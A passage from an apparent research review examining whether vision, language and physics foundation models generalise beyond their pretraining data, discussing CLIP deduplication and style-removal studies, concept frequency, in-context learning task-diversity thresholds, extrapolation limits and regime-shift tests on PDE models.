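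Measuring the finished models doesn't separate the two explanations either. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues gradually replaced parts of an image's Fourier transform with those of another image and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Some of their measures tracked the robustness of CLIP-based models better than ImageNet accuracy did, though no measure was consistently the best. These are correlations, and a model could have acquired the same sensitivity to frequency from either varied photographs or drawings.

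### Removing images close to the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP owes its robustness to near-copies of the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. About 3.1% of these sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set.

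CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. This difference alone doesn't prove that exposure helped, because the sketches that people copy around the web may also be the clearest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP without the similar images.

They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine similarity of their representations in an existing CLIP model. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set $D$, and then deleted every LAION image $x$ with

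$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in D}s(t,z).$$

The experiment started with a deduplicated version of LAION, containing about 200 million images, plus the ImageNet training set. After pruning, the LAION data were no closer to any test image than ImageNet was. ImageNet-R, in the last column, contains art and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Images removed before training | Number removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
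|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's original advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the most similar images reduced it by only 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity to the test images can't explain most of CLIP's performance.

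They cautioned that they had not measured performance on an unseen style. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar dog sketches from the training data but kept sketches of other animals and objects. Dog sketches below the similarity threshold could also stay.

### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, removed the style itself. The researchers divided images into natural images, which keep fine textures, and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, whose textures are flat or simplified. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them and applied the classifiers to the deduplicated collection. They kept only confident classifications, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also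 removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

They then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
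| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The ratio was similar for most of the rendition test sets and for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. In the two mixtures, putting renditions back recovered all the lost accuracy. This shows that the missing renditions caused the loss, rather than some other type of image the filter had removed, and that renditions aren't too hard for this network.

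These results are much closer to a memorised regime than the MOMENT results, since accuracy is high on styles in the training data and drops sharply on a style that is absent. But some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings. The model trained on natural images still got 17.81% of renditions right, whereas guessing among hundreds of classes would give about 1% or less. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on them.

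The true accuracy on an unseen style may be lower still. The classifier that selected natural images had 98% precision on the images used to set its threshold, but 95% on a separate test sample. If its precision was 95% across the whole set, nearly 3 million of the 57 million "natural" images could be renditions or mixtures of the two styles.

The 2023 and 2024 studies removed different images from the training data, which explains why their results seem to conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied the new classifiers to the 2023 training set that excluded images close to any of the six test sets, and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions. That set lacked the drawings most like the test images, but the model trained on it could still learn the style from millions of others.

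These results also affect how to interpret Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps models extrapolate. They called an image unfamiliar if it looked unlike the images in ImageNet, the task data. Sketches are unfamiliar in that sense, but a model pretrained on web images may have seen many of them. Its success on sketches shows that it can extrapolate beyond the task data, but not that it can extrapolate beyond its pretraining data.

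None of these CLIP experiments isolates the image encoder, because zero-shot classification also depends on the text phrases. A CLIP model trained on photographs might clearly separate drawings of dogs from drawings of cats, but represent them in a way that is not close to the phrases for "dog" and "cat". Training a linear head on drawings with the encoder frozen would show how much of the 22-point gap between the model trained on natural images and the model trained on the random sample comes from the encoder.

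### Familiar styles, familiar objects, new combinations

The 2023 removal left open whether CLIP could learn what a dog looks like from photographs and what sketches look like from sketches of other animals, then combine the two. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by choosing which objects appeared in which style. Their base collection was almost entirely photographs and covered every class. They added images from DomainNet, which has clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple line drawings (called Quickdraw) of the same objects.

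They divided the classes into two groups and always tested on sketches of the second group. The possible answers included both groups. In some versions they used sketches of unrelated classes, which were not among the possible answers.

| Added to photographs of all classes | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the first group | 19.2% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
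| All other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| All other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| All other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets at comparable sizes, so the differences shouldn't come from the amount of data. Adding other styles alone closed 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. Adding sketches of unrelated classes as well brought this to 70%, although the model had not seen a DomainNet sketch of any test object. Seeing a style and seeing an object can therefore help a model even when it has never seen them together.

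Yet sketches of the first group slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that, because every sketch in training showed an object from the first group, the model learned a shortcut that biased it towards those answers. Sketches of unrelated classes can create the same kind of bias, but it doesn't lower accuracy if those classes aren't possible answers. The 8.8-point difference between the two kinds of sketches, when all other styles were present, may therefore reflect the set of possible answers more than the quality of the representation. Scoring the model with only the second group as possible answers would test this.

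Quickdraw was a much clearer failure. One model was trained on all the styles but saw Quickdraw images of only some classes. It correctly classified 50.7% of Quickdraw images from those classes, but only 1.7% from the other classes, which it had seen in photographs and every other style. The shortcut can't fully explain this result, because models trained without any Quickdraw images also did badly on them.

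Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, some of which named the style. Captions that never mentioned style brought the representations of Quickdraw images closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was only 0.7%. They then compared the internal units that mattered most for classifying the same object in different styles. On one measure, the average overlap was 0.218 for Quickdraw and 0.268 for the other styles. They conclude that a model must share features across styles in its middle layers to generalise well. The difference fits this explanation but is small, and they did not alter the network to see whether more sharing would improve accuracy.

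If the explanation is right, the encoder has something like a separate set of features for Quickdraw. Testing it only on the classes it had seen in that style would hide the problem, because it does well on them. Pretraining data can include a style for only some classes, so a researcher who checks only whether the style is present may get the wrong answer.

Kempf and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers became more robust as the mix of styles widened, but CLIP consistently did better. They suggest richer captions may be the reason, so language may contribute more than Fang and colleagues' experiments suggested. Training data were still the main influence in both studies.

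### How often a model has seen a concept

Exposure is also a matter of degree, since a web collection may contain millions of pictures of dogs but only a few dozen of a rare bird. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared the frequency of 4,029 concepts in five pretraining collections with the performance of 34 models (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators). They counted a training example only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

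For CLIP, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f.$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency thus adds about the same number of points, $b$. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples added 5 points, the next 5 points would take another 9,000 examples and the 5 after that another 90,000. On this evidence there is no sharp boundary between seen and unseen concepts.

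One objection is that frequency is correlated with other causes of accuracy. The test sets include bird species, car models and types of aircraft, which are rarer on the web than dogs and also harder to tell apart. Common concepts are also more likely to have near-copies of their test images in the training data.

Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from the 200 million in deduplicated LAION and tested a CLIP model trained on the rest. Overall performance fell sharply, but frequency still predicted which concepts the model did well on, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation. In the second, they trained on synthetic images and captions. Frequency still predicted performance, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to web data. Experimenters can also use synthetic data to separate rarity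 from difficulty, provided that the rare concepts aren't harder than the common ones.

A more direct test would vary the number of training images of a single bird species and keep everything else fixed. The species would be equally hard to recognise each time, so any change in accuracy would come from its frequency. The 2024 experiments with renditions did this for a whole style, and they support the view that exposure itself matters.

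CLIP can also score low on a rare concept because of the text rather than the image, since a rare bird's name may be as uncommon in the pretraining data as its picture.

Switching to another web collection may not help with rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the collections they studied, despite differences in source and filtering. They also built Let It Wag!, a test set of rare concepts, on which models did markedly worse, including those trained on private collections. This suggests that the private collections have similar gaps.

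### Probable and improbable text

In a language model, the input and the answer are both text, and either can be more or less familiar. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that we should understand such a model through the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word. It therefore varies the probability of the input text and the probability of the correct output separately.

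One of its tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". When the task is encoding, an experimenter can vary how common the input is, while the output is gibberish that always looks improbable. Decoding reverses this, so the experimenter can vary how common the output is. Because the rule is the same for every text, a model that applies it exactly will do equally well however common the text is.

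A model that applies the rule imperfectly can still use its knowledge of common text to choose between possible answers. Let $x$ be the coded text, $y_1$ the correct answer and $y_2$ a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid y_1)}{p(x\mid y_2)}\times\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}.$$

Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours the correct answer by 20 to 1. If the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1. They favour the correct answer by 2,000 to 1 if it is the one that is 100 times as common. If the model read the letters exactly, the odds from the letters alone would be infinite, and how common each answer is wouldn't matter.

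A model may do better on probable outputs because it decodes all sentences imperfectly and fills the gaps with its knowledge of likely text, so better results on those outputs don't show that it has memorised them. In this case the failure resembles a weak general representation, even though memorisation would also produce the highest scores on familiar answers.

*Embers of Autoregression* attributes many weaknesses of language models to their training as next-word predictors, but also considers it remarkable that such a system can do rot-13 at all. Its experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. A newer model that works through the letters one at a time before answering should depend less on how common the answer is, because it reads each letter more reliably. Repeating the test on improbable sentences would show whether any dependence remains.

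### Familiar text with reversed labels

Another way to separate the familiar answer from the correct one is to reverse the labels and leave the inputs unchanged. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models film reviews in which every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive", then had the models label a new review. The labels were reversed only in the prompt, not in the pretraining data. Wen and colleagues tested copies of each model saved at many points during pretraining.

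The reviews were ordinary, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain a failure. With correct labels in the prompt, the models had high accuracy throughout most of pretraining. With reversed labels, a model that recognises the sentiment of 90% of reviews but keeps giving the usual labels would score 10%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. Such a score shows that the model still distinguishes positive from negative reviews but applies the old labelling rule, which is a case of relation shift.

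Wen and colleagues found that language models went back and forth during pretraining between the familiar answer and the rule in the prompt, even after trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). This contradicts what they describe as the typical assumption, that models progress steadily from matching patterns to generalising. The models also went back and forth when a misleading pattern came from the prompt itself. In one test, the answers to a series of sums happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve a sum that broke the sequence. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo3, an openly documented language model, got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

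These swings aren't ordinary test noise, because scores on common datasets stayed stable. A single further step of training barely changed the results, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings without removing them. But a fall from 81% to 0% may overstate how much the network changed. Every question in the test offers the same kind of wrong answer, so when the network gives the right and wrong answers similar probabilities, a modest change can reverse nearly all its choices at once. Wen and colleagues found that the probabilities swung too, though these can also change quickly near a tie.

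Larger models followed the prompt more often. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, small models consistently gave the familiar labels, while large models often gave the reversed labels. However, a 32-billion-weight model needs more computation per token than a 7-billion-weight one. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal pretraining computation, the larger ones had no advantage. The benefit of scale may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from size.

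Large models were also more consistent across datasets, but success on one was still a poor predictor of success on another. The correlation between results on IMDB and on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic classification was near zero. A model that follows reversed labels in one test may therefore not be able to override familiar answers in general.

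Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete with simpler ones for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data influence which ones the network uses. To test this, they continued training an OLMo3 checkpoint on three selections of its own pretraining data. With randomly selected data, its answers to the sums kept switching between the pattern and the correct result. The model settled on the pattern when the data were chosen because they had encouraged pattern-following in the original run, and on the correct answers when the data were chosen for the opposite effect. The experiment was small and used a single test, but it suggests that pretraining data can affect which of its abilities a model uses, as well as which ones it has.

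If models pretrained on different data are each tested at only one point in training, such a temporary swing could also look like an effect of exposure. Kempf and colleagues reduced this risk in their main comparisons by averaging results over three training runs and three consecutive passes through the data. Experiments that compare encoders pretrained on different frequency bands need the same precaution.

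## When training on varied regimes gives a rule that holds beyond them

A model pretrained on waves of 2 to 10 cycles per window could learn a rule that also works at 50 cycles, or one that stops working at 11. Both rules can have the same error on every signal in the band, so scores on that band can't show which one the model learned. More data from the same band doesn't help the model learn the general rule, but data from other bands might, by ruling out some of the narrow rules or by making one general rule easier to learn than many narrow ones.

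### Two functions that agree on the training range

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate the problem with the sine function and a polynomial that approximates it near zero:

$$T(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 12 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

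Noise makes the two functions hard to tell apart on the training range. Suppose someone takes $n$ measurements there, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between the two candidates on that range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the candidates, the probability that a test identifies it correctly is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

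where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, with 200 measurements spread evenly over the range and noise of 0.1, this limit is about 54%, little better than tossing a coin. Cross-validation and validation loss use data from the same range, so the limit applies to them too.

Without noise, precise measurements can distinguish these two functions. But other functions also fit the training range perfectly, such as one that equals the sine up to $\pi$ and then follows a straight line. Only information from outside that range can rule them out.

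Aguilar and colleagues used noise-free sine values from the training range and tested models between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They compared an ordinary network trained from scratch with two frozen foundation models, TimesFM and the tabular model TabPFN. They gave each model either $x$ or the pair $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The errors are percentages of the average size of the true values, so a model that always answers zero has an error of 100%.

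| Model | Input | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | Past values only | Not given | 8.9% |
| | Past values with $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | Not given | 1.0% |

For the network trained from scratch, changing only the input reduced the error outside the range about 520-fold, while the training loss stayed the same. The new input supplies $\sin x$, which is the correct answer, so the network only has to copy it. The experiment shows how much a correct assumption can reduce the error, but not that a network could have found that assumption itself. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%.

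TimesFM did fairly well without this help. It also forecast a sine when the past values came from the polynomial, and its forecasts were within 9.5% of the sine but 99.8% away from the polynomial. Pretraining had apparently given it a bias toward repeating patterns. That bias is useful for most seasonal series, but the past values alone can't show whether it is right for a particular series.

### What can supply the missing information

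We can choose between rules that fit equally well by assuming that the rule has a particular form. For example, we might assume that it is periodic, or that it is a power law, which becomes a straight line when both the inputs and the labels are logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues tested the power-law assumption on planets outside the solar system. They trained models to predict orbital periods, using 1,881 planets that orbit their stars within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets with wider orbits.

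Linear regression on logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the wider orbits, and its fitted exponents nearly matched Kepler's third law. A neural network had an error of 60.9% when given the same logarithms and 79.0% when given the raw measurements. So the model needed a good representation and also had to continue the relation in a straight line, which linear regression does by construction.

A slightly wrong assumption can give a lower error than the correct one inside the training range but a much higher error outside it. In a test on functions that repeat in several directions, Aguilar and colleagues gave networks periodic inputs whose frequency was 10% too low. Inside the training range, the error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, it was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs.

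A few labelled examples from just outside the training range can replace some of these assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between periodic, polynomial and raw inputs for sine data. Cross-validation on the training range selected the periodic inputs in 81% of 300 trials, while validation on a short stretch past the boundary selected them every time. A model selected this way may still fail further out, because infinitely many functions agree on both the training range and the extra stretch but differ beyond them.

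Training on many regimes has the same limitation. It excludes rules that fit only some of those regimes, but many rules that fit all of them still fail elsewhere. Variety can produce a rule that holds in new regimes only if it also affects which of the remaining rules a network tends to learn.

### How many tasks before a model stops memorising them

Researchers have studied this effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using tasks far simpler than language. The networks learn to infer a rule from examples in the prompt without updating their weights, which is called in-context learning.

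Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made each task a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with a random input $x$ and the answer

$$y=w^\top x+\text{noise}.$$

The transformer predicts each answer from the examples before it. During pretraining, $w$ comes from a fixed set of $M$ tasks, but the inputs and noise are new each time. Raventós and colleagues varied $M$ and tested the model on both the training tasks and new ones.

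They compared the transformer with two predictors. One memorises all $M$ training tasks and estimates $w$ as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Tasks that fit the examples in the prompt get large weights. The other predictor, ridge regression, works for any task. It calculates the $w$ that best fits the examples, with a slight pull towards zero.

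The memorising predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss because it exploits the fact that only $M$ tasks occur in pretraining, so a transformer that minimised this loss perfectly would do poorly on new tasks. With the sine and the polynomial, the training data didn't determine which rule was right, whereas here the narrow rule has a lower pretraining loss than the general one, though its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

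When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer made errors that closely matched the memorising predictor's. With more tasks, its errors moved towards those of ridge regression, and it clearly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues then trained for longer, or with more sequences per step, without adding tasks. This extra training made the transformer's predictions more like the memorising predictor's when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression's when it was above.

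A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, about 2,900 tasks. When it trained on fewer than about 1,000 tasks, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later moved away. The turning point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so it took about twice as long to reach with four times as many tasks. A test halfway through training could therefore have shown a general rule that the finished model no longer used.

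*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar change from memorising to generalising in a task about drawing balls from urns, so the effect isn't limited to linear regression. But the new tasks in the regression experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result shows that a model can handle new tasks that fall between many scattered training tasks, which is easier than handling tasks from a region it never saw.

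### Functions outside the pretrained families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found much less success outside the training data. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on several families of functions, again with examples in the prompt. In one experiment, half the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. The transformer did about as well on each family as one trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family from the examples.

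They then trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves. It fitted both kinds well, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, and erratic when both contributed substantially. Learning to fit each family therefore didn't teach the model to combine them, just as CLIP had trouble recognising simple line drawings of objects it had seen in every other style.

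They also tested sine waves at unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, with a value above 5 occurring about once in 44 million draws. The model did well at common frequencies, but its performance fell steeply as the frequencies became rarer. This resembles a memorised band, but a fast wave is also harder to identify from a few points. Failure on very slow waves would be better evidence of memorisation, since these waves are nearly straight over a short range and should be easy to fit.

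Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pretraining data than on a general ability to extrapolate. But their mixtures contained only two families, so the results don't show what a model would learn from a mixture of a hundred.

### When training tasks cover enough directions

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied the spread of the training tasks rather than their number. Each task was again a linear function, this time defined by a vector of ten hidden numbers. Goddard and colleagues fixed the vector's length at 1, so tasks differed only in direction. They chose a central direction and trained only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of it. These tasks form a cap on a sphere, which covers the whole sphere when $\phi=180^\circ$.

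They trained 12 transformers with ten layers each, raising $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt held 50 examples, and the test tasks came from narrow bands at different angles from the centre of the cap. When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the error was low inside the cap and rose outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low in every direction, even for tasks almost opposite the centre. When $\phi$ was about 120°, those tasks were about 55° from the nearest training task.

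The 120° angle is measured from the centre of the cap to its edge, so in ten dimensions the cap covers about 94% of all directions. The transformer had to extend its rule to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the switch occurs at about the same angle, but the cap covers 75% of directions. The share of tasks covered therefore doesn't determine the threshold by itself.

Linear functions also make extrapolation easier than usual. Once $\phi$ exceeds 90°, the exact opposite of every missing task is in the training data, so the model could solve a missing task by reversing the signs of the answers. This shortcut can't explain why the switch happens at 120° instead of 90°, but few real tasks have one like it.

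Even so, the model's success outside the cap didn't follow from its training objective. The best predictor for the training data always picks a task inside the cap, so it fails on tasks far from it. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this predictor on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre, although their errors there stayed high until the cap reached about 120°.

With short prompts, the transformers trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap. Ten hidden numbers can't be determined from fewer than ten examples without some assumption about them, and ordinary least squares, a standard method, makes no such assumption. Training on a wider cap loses this advantage but produces a rule that works elsewhere. *Beyond Data Scarcity* found a different drawback of variety, called frequency confusion, in which unrelated frequencies in the training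 data increased the error on the target one.

The angle at which the switch happens depends on the task. It was about 135° both when Goddard and colleagues added noise to the answers and when they turned the problem into classification. For small nonlinear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the networks' weights. They also trained 480 models, varying the number of tasks and the cap size. Models trained on fewer tasks needed a wider cap before they generalised to the opposite side of the sphere, and with too few tasks they failed even inside the cap.

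### Would a large model make the same switch?

Some evidence suggests that it would. Goddard and colleagues found the switch at the same angle in transformers with two, three and ten layers. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that when tasks lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, variety among them can allow generalisation to regions with zero probability in training. Its experiments with transformers such as GPT-2 agree with the theory.

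But Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or widening the network raised the number of training tasks needed, probably because a larger network can memorise more of them. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered that number. A larger model may train on many more tasks than a small one, but it can also memorise more of them. Either could grow faster, so we can't tell from the number of tasks alone which rule the model will learn.

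The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo3 is more than 3,000 times as large as the transformer that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained. The data also differ. In the regression experiments, tasks are equally common, whereas in web text some are millions of times as common as others. The angle between two regression tasks measures their similarity, but there is no agreed way to measure the angle between, say, translation and arithmetic. The thresholds of 120° and 32,768 tasks therefore have no direct counterpart in a language model.

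The effect of variety on what a network learns may carry over from small models to larger ones. Experimenters could test this by pretraining language models of several sizes on growing numbers of task types, keeping the total amount of text fixed and leaving one type out. If performance on the missing type jumped at some level of variety, and the jump persisted after longer training, that would resemble the switch in the small models. CLIP did better on sketches after training on other styles, which shows that variety can help a larger model, but the improvement was partial and doesn't establish a threshold.

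### A grid of physical regimes

Physical simulations allow a similar test on published foundation models, because researchers can generate any regime. Physics foundation models learn to continue solutions of partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as pressure or temperature change over space and time. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, turbulent fluids and chemical reactions. Each model saw five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

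For each kind of dynamics, Chu and colleagues built a grid of 25 test regimes. One axis has five levels of complexity in the starting state. The other has five dynamic scales, set by how many simulation frames they skipped, if any, so that more or less changes between one frame and the next. The training data covered only three cells: small changes with simple starting states, medium changes with moderately complex ones, and large changes with complex ones. The other cells include new combinations of familiar levels and levels outside the training range.

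Skipping frames lowers the sampling rate but doesn't change the physics, like recording a temperature daily instead of hourly. The five input frames show how fast the state is changing, so a model that has learned a general rule could adjust to the new rate.

Chu and colleagues measure the error $E$ of each predicted frame relative to the size of the true one and average it over the frames. Their ShiftDamage score for a cell $c$ is then

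$$\text{ShiftDamage}(c)=\frac{E(c)}{\text{average of }E\text{ over the three seen cells}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it does on seen cells, and a score of 4 means its error is four times as high. The table compares models trained mostly on the simple seen cell with models trained mostly on the complex one. Both groups had the same amount of data.

| Test cells | Error, mostly simple data | Error, mostly complex data | ShiftDamage, mostly simple data | ShiftDamage, mostly complex data |
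|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of seen levels | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Complexity outside the range | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Dynamic scale outside the range | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

Models trained mostly on complex data have lower errors in every row but higher ShiftDamage in all the shifted cells. For dynamic scales outside the range, the error fell by about 3%, while the error on seen cells fell by about 7%. ShiftDamage is a ratio with the seen-cell error as its denominator, so it can rise even when predictions in the shifted cells improve.

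The average ratio also overstates the typical loss. With mostly simple data, the average error for unseen dynamic scales is 1.8 times the average for seen cells, but the average ShiftDamage is 4.33. This is because ShiftDamage is averaged over separate ratios, a few of which are very large because the seen error is tiny. In the Fisher–KPP reaction–diffusion model, for instance, the median seen error was 0.011, so an error of 0.055 would count as a fivefold increase. Across all models trained on an even mix of the three seen cells, the median ShiftDamage for unseen dynamic scales was 1.9 and the mean was 4.8.

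The wave equation gives the clearest evidence of features tied to the regimes seen in training. Its ShiftDamage was about 9 for most starting states, both when frames changed more than in training and when they changed less. Smaller changes should make prediction easier, since even repeating the last frame would be more accurate. A general difficulty with fast dynamics therefore can't explain the failure on slower dynamics.

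Comparing models of different sizes raises the same problem with the denominator. When the dynamic scale was outside the range, with or without a change in complexity, ShiftDamage averaged 4.22 for small pretrained models, 6.28 for large ones and 3.24 for medium-sized models trained from scratch. According to Chu and colleagues, larger and pretrained models often reduce errors more on seen cells than on shifted ones. If a hypothetical larger model halved the seen error from 0.10 to 0.05 but cut the shifted error by only a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30, ShiftDamage would rise from 4 to 6.

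This is probably because fine-tuning uses only the seen cells. Extra capacity and pretrained features help the model fit those cells, including details that apply only there, and the training loss doesn't penalise a rule that fails elsewhere. The large models still had the lowest error over the whole grid in 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics, so a higher ratio is a poor reason to reject a large model.

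Pretraining had mixed effects. Compared with training the same medium-sized network from scratch, it increased the error over the whole grid in 15 of the 40 combinations. The error rose by 2.3% on average, but only because pretraining roughly tripled the error of a model called Poseidon on Fisher–KPP. Without that case, the error would have fallen by about 2.7% on average.

Chu and colleagues conclude that more complex training data isn't enough for robust generalisation. But their three training mixtures contain the same three cells in different proportions, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of adding regimes. In all three mixtures, large changes between frames are correlated with complex starting states. A model can learn to rely on that correlation, which may be why new combinations of familiar levels did about as much harm as unfamiliar levels of complexity. Training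 on three, six and twelve cells with the same total amount of data would better test the effect of variety.

### From fluids to shocks and fractures

The physics can also be new. Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, fine-tuned POSEIDON and MORPH, two models pretrained mainly on fluids, on simulations of very different physics. One set shows explosions driving shock waves through layers of metal and plastic, and the other shows cracks spreading through tungsten. Each model had to predict the last frame from the first frame alone. Rautela and colleagues also trained the same networks from scratch, so any difference between the two versions comes from pretraining.

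Pretraining helped most when there were few simulations to train on, and even then it cut the error by about half at most. The advantage shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,600 simulations for shocks and from 4,000 to 64,000 for fractures. Pretraining made MORPH's results on fractures worse. It improved POSEIDON's results on both tasks, but on shocks a MORPH network trained from scratch beat the pretrained POSEIDON at every training set size.

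That last comparison gives little evidence about the physics each model had learned. To fit POSEIDON's input format, Rautela and colleagues shrank the shock images from 1,120 × 400 points to 128 × 128, then scaled its predictions back up before scoring them. Shocks and material boundaries are sharp, so some of POSEIDON's error probably comes from lost detail. The fracture images needed no resizing, and on them POSEIDON was slightly more accurate than MORPH (errors of 0.037 and 0.041) when both were pretrained and had all the training data.

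MORPH's pretraining data were more varied than POSEIDON's. They covered one, two and three dimensions and included chemical reactions and magnetised fluids, while POSEIDON's came from two types of fluid equation. Yet pretraining made only MORPH worse on fractures, and none of its pretraining data contained a crack. This suggests that the number of different regimes matters less than whether they share something with the new one. It doesn't show that variety was harmful, because the two networks also differ in design.

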